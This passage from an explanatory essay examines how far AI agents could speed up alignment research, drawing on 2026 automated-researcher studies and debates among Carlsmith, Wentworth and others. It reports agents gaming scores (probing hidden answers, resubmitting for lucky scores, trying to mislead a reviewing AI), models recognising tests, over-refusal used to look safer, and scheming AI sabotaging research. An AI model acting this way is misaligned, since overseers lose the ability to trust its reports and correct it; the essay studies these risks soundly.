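- P grows only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, so automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

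A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to E/A, where A is the level of technology, and R quadruples whenever A doubles. Suppose also that P starts equal to R and the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| Growth in P for each doubling of A | Months for each of the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 months |
| 3 times | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 28.9 months |
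| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months |

Raw research input grows equally strongly with technology in all three rows. The rows differ in how quickly researchers learn to use more of it at once, which Trammell says hardly anyone has studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. This would show when extra agents begin to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point.

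### Experiments and coordination

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research is not perfectly parallel. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips therefore let a project run more experiments at once, but don't finish each one sooner. Faster chips would shorten each experiment. A project also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far too many to store or test.

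The other is coordination. A million AI researchers have to make different plans, learn from each other's results, choose which directions to pursue and combine what they find. Trammell thinks they may be much better at this than people, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of education. He thinks this might bring a large one-time increase in P, though not an unlimited one.

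Two AI engineering experiments from October 2026 show the problem on a small scale. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), three AI workers tried to improve the same software. When the system withheld their individual assignments, all three wrote the same kind of new function in one round, and none improved the score. Later in the same run, two workers submitted code that was identical except for one label.

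*AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of organising four agents that were trying to make programs for AI chips run faster. It tested two OpenAI models on four tasks, which gave seven comparable results because one model failed one task every time. Agents that shared experience produced faster programs than independent agents in five of the seven cases and slower ones in the other two. When the agents also had specialised roles, their programs took 2–27% less time to run than the independent agents' programs in all seven. The gains suggest that organisation matters even for four agents, but the comparison doesn't show how much better four agents do than one.

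Copies of one model may also choose the same work because they think alike. Trammell regards this as a severe limitation today. Even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, they would have similar biases. He thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, the physicist who disagreed with Einstein about it. This matters for alignment if the field has the wrong concepts, because thousands of copies could share the same mistake. But Trammell expects developers to find ways of making AI researchers more varied than people, because a neural network is much easier to retrain than a person.

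Better judgement could help even if the number of useful researchers stayed the same. Trammell notes that each AI researcher may become more intelligent much faster than a person can. A researcher who avoids unpromising approaches could lower D in the formula for a chain of steps, and also finish each step sooner.

One reader of Trammell's argument thought AI systems would probably overcome most of the coordination problem by learning continually and sharing their internal states directly instead of writing to each other. If so, the time experiments take would become the more important limit.

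A further limit appears if AI can do most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the greatest possible research capacity with unlimited computing power as

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The number σ, between 0 and 1 here, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, capacity can't exceed 100 times L. A project with 100 human researchers would then have the capacity of at most 10,000, fewer than Finnveden's 46,000. If σ is close to 0, the limit falls to 10 times L, which is what Amdahl's law gives when 90% of the work takes no time at all.

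These limits also apply to capabilities research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the time between one round of AI improvement and the next probably can't get arbitrarily close to zero. It suggests progress might accelerate as AI replaces people, then settle into very fast but steady exponential growth. Work on more dangerous systems might therefore have to wait for experiments and better coordination.

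How a project divides AI labour between alignment and capabilities research may matter more for aligning its AI in time than how much labour it has. As with economic growth, if every step in both fields speeds up equally, the field that would have finished first still does. Running more copies of the AI researchers could make matters worse, because they may bring superintelligence much closer without shortening the sequence of steps that alignment requires. A project gains most when it can assign its AI researchers to alignment and hold back capabilities research, which is why Carlsmith and Finnveden both want developers to be able to slow down.

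## What automated alignment experiments have shown

Carlsmith expected AI to take over experimental alignment research first. Anthropic published three studies between March and August 2026 that support this expectation for problems on which a computer can score every attempt. Its researchers gave such problems to automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and judge alignment experiments with little human help.

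What these results imply about serial time depends on whether the agents made progress by trying many things at once or by learning from one round before starting the next. An experimenter could separate the two by varying the number of agents with the number of rounds fixed, and then doing the reverse. None of the three studies did this, but each gives some indication of the answer.

### Thirty rounds of safety training

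*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated system that corrects a model's unsafe behaviour, starting from a single example. The system proposes kinds of request that might trigger the same behaviour, tries them on the model and uses the results to propose more. Ten rounds produce 2,000 to 2,400 requests, half of them harmless. The system then trains the model about 30 times, changing the training data and settings after each attempt.

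The main test used Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. On an outside test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. Its score on an outside test of political neutrality rose from 46% to 70%, and its general abilities hardly changed. The system improved a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B, much less. It had to use ordinary data for 85% of the training to keep that model from losing other abilities, and sycophancy fell by little more than two percentage points.

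Zhang and colleagues also tried a method without rounds. They generated ten times as many requests as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst answers, and trained the model on corrected versions. They tested this method on one type of jailbreak, a request written to get around a model's safety training. The model still misbehaved on 19% of the validation requests, above the target of less than 5%. Generating more requests is easy to do in parallel, so this is some evidence that working in rounds helped more than generating more requests. But A3 also adjusted the mix of training data, which could explain part of its advantage. The study did not compare A3 with a human team.

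### A weak model supervising a stronger one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) studied a small version of this problem. Jan Leike, a co-author, had proposed automating alignment research four years earlier. In the task, a weak model labels training examples and gets some wrong. The researcher has to find a way to train a stronger model on those labels so that the stronger model outperforms the weak one.

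The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − W)/(C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and C is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 80%, the score is 0.75.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

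This result doesn't show that an agent is four times as good as a person. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from choosing whatever happened to do well on that test.

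Agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a task about judging computer code, agents ran the code and read off the result. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified such entries.

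The best method carried over to new tasks, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human result. Another method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, and gained half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. The trial therefore doesn't show how the 0.97 method would do on a large model.

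The study cannot separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more time, because its charts add all the agents' hours together, so that nine agents working for one hour count the same as one agent working for nine. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But training a model once in this study could take almost two hours. If 800 agents had shared the 800 hours, each would have had one hour, perhaps too little to finish a single experiment, and none could have used another's results.

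The team learned that extra agents add little if they all pursue similar ideas. When the nine agents started with the same instructions, they soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human result. When each started with a different and deliberately vague direction, they reached 0.97. This result fits well with Trammell's worry about copies that share biases.

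In early trials, the team also had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, which any number of agents could have tested at once. The results were much worse than when agents chose each idea after seeing how earlier ones had done. Many ideas sounded good but failed, and agents that had committed to them could not change course. These trials are only weak evidence that working in sequence helps, because the list contained too many similar ideas and the team did not repeat the trials at full scale.

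### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a wider range of problems. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 shared a survey of earlier research, a forum and a table of results. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and another AI checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. A run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped improving.

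Each problem had between three and five tests. If a model scored b before training and s afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the method closed a share c of the gap on that test:

c = (s − b)/(1 − b)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k). With two tests, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other scores 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on at least one test scores zero.

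| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Size of the larger model in the transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of success but not the user's aim | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8 times |
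| Social bias | Writes differently about different groups | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes power it does not need | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's opinion | 26% | 2 times |

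The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to larger models. Anthropic's pages mention models 4.5 times as large for deception and 4.7 times as large for power seeking. The second figure is the largest in the study.

The agents needed several good tests to find methods that transferred. One team worked on prompt injection with a single test and found a method that closed 71% of the gap on that test. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection test and made the model 12% worse on a third.

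The improvements may also have weakened the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. The models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with AI safety research experience to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. They wrote 30 proposals, spending up to eight hours on each, but could not test or revise them. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures. For three of the failures, every human proposal either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities. The scoring rule disadvantaged people who could not run experiments, because a proposal scored zero if it failed to improve the result on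 even one test.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first averages the best method from each of several runs and the second averages all six human proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. If that method is the one that closed 82% of the gap, the best human proposal closed about 68%.

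The five agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human proposal. At $4 an hour for each agent, that cost about $128, plus the use of the chips. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents were much cheaper but not clearly much faster. On the four failures where a human proposal scored above zero, they needed 8.6 hours, slightly longer than any one person had spent. But the agents' hours included training and testing models, which the people did not have to do, so these times can't be used to test Finnveden's estimate of serial speed. The agents' main advantage was that they could test about 150 methods and keep improving them.

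#### Rounds and copies

In a run of 150 methods, each of the five agents had about 30 rounds. Later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones, which would not be expected if the agents were guessing independently, so working in sequence seems to have helped. The returns fell quickly, though. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days. If each round took two days, 30 rounds would take two months, however many agents took part.

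Chen and colleagues tested whether agents gain from building on one another's work. On sycophancy, after each team had tried 150 methods, five agents that shared their results had closed 23.3% of the gap, while five that could not see one another's results had closed 17.1%. Sharing might explain the higher score, but the researchers ran each version only once, and scores in repeated runs varied by more than this difference.

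Different starting points helped much less than they had in April. On jailbreaks, agents that began with five different human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The extra variety from the human ideas disappeared within about 20 methods, or four rounds each. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which covers three automated research runs at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, also reports that independent reruns ended up with the same strategies and failures.

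The agents in the August study cheated less successfully than those in April. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Large teams may also need closer supervision than single agents. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

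### A week of work on larger models

Chen and colleagues also ran two longer experiments, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each, twelve agents worked for seven days on ten failures at once. If a method improved m of the ten, its score was m/10 times the geometric mean of the percentages of the gap it closed on those m. A method that closed 20% of the gap on all ten would score 20.

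| Time since the start | Best score, 32-billion model | Best score, 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the smaller model, the agents reached more than half of their final score in the first two hours. Each agent submitted a model about once every six hours on average, so few had probably finished more than one or two rounds by then, and most of that early progress must have come from trying several things at once. On the larger model, the agents reached only about a ninth of their final score in the first two hours and gained the rest in later rounds. The balance between parallel and sequential progress can therefore differ greatly even between two versions of the same task.

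Extra time eventually stopped helping. The agents' last 80 hours on the larger model did not improve its best score. On the smaller one, they found a version that scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Most of the other rejected versions had the same fault. Refusing more requests was an easy way to make a model look safer, and in a week the agents did not find a way to match the 48.0 without making the model less helpful.

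Another experiment came closer to the plan of having each generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

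The best set contained only about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The comparison is uneven because Sonnet 5 was improving the model on the same ten failures that the test measured, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to cover much more. Chen and colleagues say that the result does not directly apply to overall alignment. They did not check whether the improvement would survive long further training on other tasks.

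### Research questions without a score

In all these experiments, people chose the problem and built the tests before the agents started. The experiments therefore did not test whether agents can find the right concepts for a new problem, or notice a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has a test for. Soares's long chunks consist mostly of work like this.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions of two research papers that were not yet public and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well in the August study. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days,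 $3,000 for using the model and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then judged the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the experiments badly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. One reviewer said that the agent had tested a few signals, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal existed. The agents had, however, reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computer systems and run hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

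The two agents did not fail for lack of time, and an extra day changed little. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small experiments that could not have shown whether the ideas would work, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding warnings rather than looking for a better approach.

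More rounds help only if an agent changes direction after a bad result. The August agents received a number after each attempt, so they could see which methods were working. The agents in this study received criticism and had to decide which parts were serious. The AI reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. Because the agents gave all the objections similar weight, running them 15 times as fast would probably have produced the same weak paper sooner.

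Two papers are a very small sample, and only the first is closely related to alignment. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work and had already spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw almost all the same faults, so the result does not depend on one company's model. They plan further tests with newer models. They did not compare different numbers of agents, so their study does not show whether a large and varied team would have found a better approach.

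### Weeks saved at OpenAI

AI companies also report that their models speed up their own research. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. They point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for the model does not mention this.

How much a given number of saved weeks speeds up a piece of work depends on how long the work would otherwise have taken. Saving three weeks on a six-week job doubles its speed, while saving three weeks on a six-month project makes it only about 13% faster. The project finishes earlier only if the saved weeks were part of its longest chain of dependent steps.

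The later stages of training include both alignment and capabilities work, and OpenAI's statement does not reveal which of the two gained more.

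## Which steps AI researchers may not shorten

Some steps of alignment research might take as long as they do now even if AI does most of the work. Somebody has to check the results, people may need to understand them, and developers first have to make sure they can trust the AIs doing the research. A different objection is that automation will speed up capabilities research before it speeds up alignment research.

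Suppose alignment research will take T years and superintelligence is G years away. The time people need to check, understand and trust results adds to T, while faster capabilities research lowers G. A pause in capabilities research would raise G without changing how long people need to check a result. Better checking methods would lower T.

### Three ways to judge research

Carlsmith published his essay on automating alignment research in April 2025. In it he sorts research by how people can judge the results.

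Research is easiest to judge when its goal is to improve a measured number. For example, developers of language models measure how well a model predicts text, so they can see at once whether a new method helps. Alignment research has some such measures too, such as how often a model flatters its users, and the automated experiments of 2026 depended on them.

In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed, what the result means and what to try next. These judgments are less exact, but data and mathematics rule out many mistakes, and fields such as physics and biology have made clear progress. He puts most experiments on AI models in this group. They have an advantage over experiments in biology because they run at the speed of computers and researchers can examine every part of a model.

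Conceptual research is the hardest to judge because people can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements often last a very long time. In alignment, conceptual research includes theories of what an agent is, descriptions of dangers nobody has yet observed, and safety cases, which are overall arguments that a system is safe to use.

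This division differs from Soares's. Soares gave general relativity as one example of work that needs years of thought by one person, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test it. A faster thinker might have found the theory sooner. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit at once, but testing whether the Sun bends starlight as Einstein predicted required a total solar eclipse. Astronomers did not get good enough photographs until 1919, more than three years after Einstein finished the theory. AI that thinks faster would shorten the search for a theory much more than it would shorten a wait of this kind.

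Carlsmith assumes that making superintelligence safe will take some conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP, a trustworthy AI that can do expert-level research, won't require major conceptual advances. Developers don't have to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics, and he thinks they may likewise not have to do much conceptual alignment research to build an AI that can do it.

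AI researchers could then run experiments on how to judge conceptual work. They might keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. They might also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them. To test predictions, they could ask a model about events after its training data ended.

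One reader of the essay raised a difficulty with such experiments. Training might teach an AI to produce research that looks good to people. On problems that people can check, such research is hard to tell apart from good research. The two would diverge only on harder problems, where people could not see the difference. Planting mistakes avoids part of this difficulty, because the experimenter knows where the mistakes are. But experimenters can plant only the kinds of mistake they already understand.

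### Gaps that nobody notices

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought Carlsmith had underestimated how much conceptual thinking ordinary science needs (*All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*). When he looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. He suspected that the shorter figure was actually the time the chemicals take to drift out of the space between cells. Repeating both measurements would only confirm both numbers, so someone first has to suspect that one of the experiments measured the wrong thing.

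Carlsmith replied that he was classifying research by how people can check it, regardless of the kind of thinking it takes. Biologists can probably test Wentworth's explanation once somebody proposes it.

Wentworth then asked what happens when nobody proposes the explanation. Suppose a researcher asks an AI whether a paper is missing an important idea. The researcher can usually check whether an idea the AI names matters, but has no way to confirm an answer that nothing is missing. Wentworth had already encountered this problem when language models failed to mention a basic confusion in work he showed them.

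Another commenter suggested heavily training an AI to raise useful points, or accepting one that was not much worse at this than human researchers. Wentworth answered that the training plan relied on an assumption nobody could verify. He added that heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well, tends to teach models to game the score. Some of the agents in the 2026 experiments gamed their scores.

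Carlsmith replied that other research has the same problem. A company that asks an AI for a more efficient model design can test the designs it gets, but can't tell whether the AI has overlooked a better one. He wanted to know why alignment would be harder to automate than other fields, which general pessimism about training did not explain. Wentworth mostly agreed. He had said that market pressure would lead developers to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary science needs it. He still worried that developers might need very different training methods to do this, in which case other expectations about AI could also be wrong.

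The comparison with other fields is less reassuring because a missed gap could do more harm in AI safety. A company that overlooks a better design loses some efficiency and can try again later, but missing a flaw in the safety case for a superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again, as Carlsmith argues in his essay.

Markets may also reward AI companies for getting good results without anyone learning to judge the AI's plans. In another reader's example, an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to reward it if it earns a billion. After receiving the money, the owner waits a year before giving the reward, in case lawyers, accountants or the police find something wrong. The owner only has to judge the outcome, and most business could work this way. This arrangement would not prevent an AI takeover, because nobody could withhold the reward after a takeover.

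Even so, much of the checking need not take long, because many reviewers can work at once. Suppose each AI reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing an ordinary gap in a paper, but 10% of gaps are of a kind that no copy of the model can notice. If the reviewers otherwise work independently, the chance that k of them all miss a gap is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^k.

In this invented example, the chance of missing an error is 55% with one reviewer, about 13% with five and just over 10% with twenty. Adding more copies cannot bring it below 10%. Getting below that would take a different kind of model, an experiment or a person with a new idea, and any of these might take a long time to arrive. Checking therefore adds serial time when the reviewers all have the same blind spot.

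### How fast people can follow

Finnveden estimated that AI researchers could work at 15 times human speed, but warned that human supervisors might hold them back by being too slow or too few. In his example, AI researchers invent new programming languages and write huge programs in them, and a person might then have to decide whether one line creates a security weakness.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated how much more AI agents could write than people could read. Ten thousand agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read about 100 million words a day. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI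 computing power, which grows about 3.3-fold a year, the ratio would be about a million after four years.

Lermen supports the idea of running so many agents partly by saying that Wen and colleagues ran thousands, but their experiment used nine. His argument does not depend on the exact number, because Finnveden's example, with chips from early 2023, already produces more than twice as many tokens a second.

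But this reading can be done in parallel, since ten times as many readers could read ten times as much. Supervisors also don't need to read everything. Most of the tokens would be working notes, and the head of a human laboratory doesn't follow every thought its scientists have. However, somebody has to choose what the supervisors see. If an AI summarises the work at a ratio of 10,000 to one, they are relying on it to include whatever would have worried them.

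For serial time, the important quantity is how fast one person can understand a long line of research. People usually understand a result much faster than they could have discovered it. Physics students learn in a few years what took generations to work out. Let r be the time a person needs to understand the research, divided by the time people would have needed to do it themselves. If people study the work while AI researchers produce it at s times human speed, a chain that would take people D years takes at least

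T ≥ D × max(1/s, r).

| Time to understand, as a share of time to discover | AI at 15 times human speed | AI at 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1/10 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1/50 | 20 months | 6 months |

The table is for a 25-year chain. In every row but the last, a faster AI would save no time, because people are already the slower part. Even in those rows, people finish much sooner than if they had done the research themselves.

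The formula assumes that the AI researchers don't have to wait for approval after each step. Carlsmith proposes working this way, with people stepping in only when they find a problem. In the discussion of his essay, he added that this could make alignment research radically faster even if people insisted on understanding it. Supervisors would mainly delay when people started relying on the finished result.

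He also noted that this works only if things are going well. If people find a serious mistake six months after an AI made it, AI researchers at 15 times human speed may have built seven and a half years' worth of work on top of it. In the worst case, they have to spend another six months replacing that work. Three such mistakes, one after another, would turn a 20-month project into a 38-month one. Stopping for approval before the steps that most later work depends on may therefore save time.

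People may also review less carefully over time. Lermen points out that people who watch an automated process tend to stop double-checking it after the first few rounds go well. False alarms can make them complacent too. A plan in which people intervene only when they notice a problem works only if they keep looking for one, possibly through years of good results.

### Trusting the researchers

So far the AI researchers have been making honest mistakes. A misaligned AI might instead withhold good ideas or deliberately produce faulty work. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code. A review that catches ordinary mistakes may miss the ones an employee has tried to hide. Scientists usually check the work of colleagues who are mostly trying to get things right, so their good record is weaker evidence that they could check an AI trying to mislead them.

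Developers therefore need some reason to trust an AI researcher before they rely on it, especially for conceptual work. This means some alignment research has to happen before automation, at human speed.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the steps that AI researchers may not shorten include the core of the alignment problem. In their 2025 book, they accept that AI might help people study what goes on inside AI systems. They reject the more ambitious plan of having AI solve alignment, because an AI capable of solving it would be too dangerous to trust until alignment had already been solved. If they are right, a project can't use fast AI researchers for the longest chain of steps, however many chips it has.

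Carlsmith replies that the AI researchers need only match the best human experts. Systems at that level are far short of superintelligence and may not scheme against their developers at all. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. If later models did, developers might be able to detect and prevent it. He also considers getting useful research from scheming AI systems by giving them only work that people can check very thoroughly. He finds this frightening and wants developers to look first for another plan, such as slowing down.

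Experiments are much easier to check thoroughly than theory. Developers could therefore have AI researchers improve tests and tools without fully trusting them, but would need to trust them more before accepting their new theory of minds. MIRI's objection is strongest against handing the theory over to AI researchers.

The argument also depends on what kind of AI can do the work. Carlsmith thinks that only AIs with long-term goals would scheme, and that AIs doing alignment research might not need such goals if each one did a limited task. A reader objected that fitting the pieces into a coherent plan is itself one of the tasks. Carlsmith was willing to assume that AI researchers would have to make and pursue long-term plans, and thought this changed his analysis very little. The assumption does weaken one of his reasons for expecting them not to scheme, though he has others.

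Developers might also have to build trust in AI researchers more than once. Each new generation could differ from the last in ways that matter, so developers might test each one before using it. If every generation needed three months of tests, ten generations would add two and a half years, no matter how fast the research went in between. Many of the tests could run in parallel, and trusted older models could do much of the work, but observing how a model behaves over three months of continuous research would still take three months.

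### Capabilities research may speed up first

Even if AI makes alignment research much faster, it may speed up capabilities research more, or sooner. Lermen thinks this is likely because capabilities research has better measures of success. Developers can train a model on mathematics and programming problems and check its answers automatically, but he says properties such as honesty and not seeking power are hard to define and score.

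His example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The best models solved about 20% of them when the benchmark appeared in 2024, and several solved more than 85% by early 2026. The example also shows that capability measures can mislead. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, because models had seen some of the problems in training and some of the tests rejected correct solutions.

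Another problem with alignment tests is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only until it is over. Recognising a mathematics test would help less, because the model would still have to solve the problems. Lermen cites Anthropic's results for its Claude Mythos Preview model. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in only about 1% of transcripts, but researchers who examined its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%.

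Capabilities research was already moving fast without this help. According to the estimates Lermen uses, AI computing power doubles every seven months, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months. Together, these trends double effective computing power every 3.7 months, because 1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7. Lermen expects AI that improves AI research to shorten the period in which people can study systems of roughly human ability, though he acknowledges that slow experiments or a chip shortage could prevent this.

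#### A forecast for ten areas of research

One forecaster tried to work out which areas of AI research would become ten times faster first. He chose five safety areas and five capabilities areas, and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI should speed up more easily. He combined his ratings with those of three AI models, giving his own five-eighths of the weight. He then took a weighted average of the factors, giving the most weight to how easily people can judge results and how much extra labour helps when computing power stays the same.

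| Area | Ease of judging results | Benefit from extra labour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | |
| Understanding what goes on inside models | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |
| Supervising AI on hard tasks | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Preventing harm from untrustworthy AI | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| **Capabilities** | | | |
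| Better methods for initial training | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Better methods for later training | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Producing training data | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Software that lets models act as agents | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| More efficient training and use | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |

The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. The forecaster concluded that most capabilities research would reach a tenfold speedup first, though he had spent only about a week on the question and asked readers to take the result lightly.

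Almost all of this difference comes from how easily results can be judged. Without that factor, and with the other weights unchanged, the averages are 6.02 and 5.94, which is practically a tie. Capabilities research also gains because companies have a greater financial interest in it, more of its work is routine, and scheming AI seems less likely to sabotage it. In the forecast, these three advantages are roughly offset by safety research's lower dependence on computing power. The forecast therefore mostly restates the dispute about checking results. It also leaves out how well the work in each area can be divided among many researchers, so a high rating does not show that AI would shorten an area's longest chain of sequential steps.

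The order in which AI speeds up the two kinds of research could matter a great deal. In one of the forecaster's illustrations, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 and alignment research ten times faster in 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make 20 years of progress at its old pace, while alignment research would make little more than two. If the dates were reversed, alignment researchers could get through 20 years of a 25-year chain before capabilities research sped up.

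In the best reply to the forecast, a commenter thought capabilities research would lose its convenient ways of measuring progress. An AI that can already do most week-long tasks has to attempt longer ones before developers can see whether a change has improved it. If each test takes a week, developers can run only about 52 in sequence in a year, however fast their AI researchers think. The half-hour training runs in the August 2026 alignment experiments would allow 48 rounds in a day. The commenter expected researchers in many areas of alignment to keep learning from short tasks like these.

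He made exceptions for initial training, where developers can still measure how well a model predicts text, and for efficiency, where they only need to keep its abilities the same. A lot of capabilities research therefore still has quick tests. The comparison also favours alignment partly because its most direct test, giving an AI enough power to take over and watching what it does, is too dangerous to run. Researchers instead use shorter tests whose connection to the real danger is less certain.

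Carlsmith accepts that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. He is hopeful about alignment partly because its experiments often need much less computing power. He makes an exception for experiments that repeat a model's initial training, which could become very expensive.

Companies can also influence whether safety or capabilities research uses a new model first. The forecaster suggests letting safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. At Finnveden's speed, a 25-year chain of steps would take 20 of these months, one with each of 20 new models, if no step needed a slower human check.

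## How much longer a safe project would take

A careful project may finish after a careless one even if AI speeds up alignment research, and it then needs a lead at least as long as the difference. In his 2017 page on development time, Yudkowsky proposed a minimum for this difference. He compared two projects:

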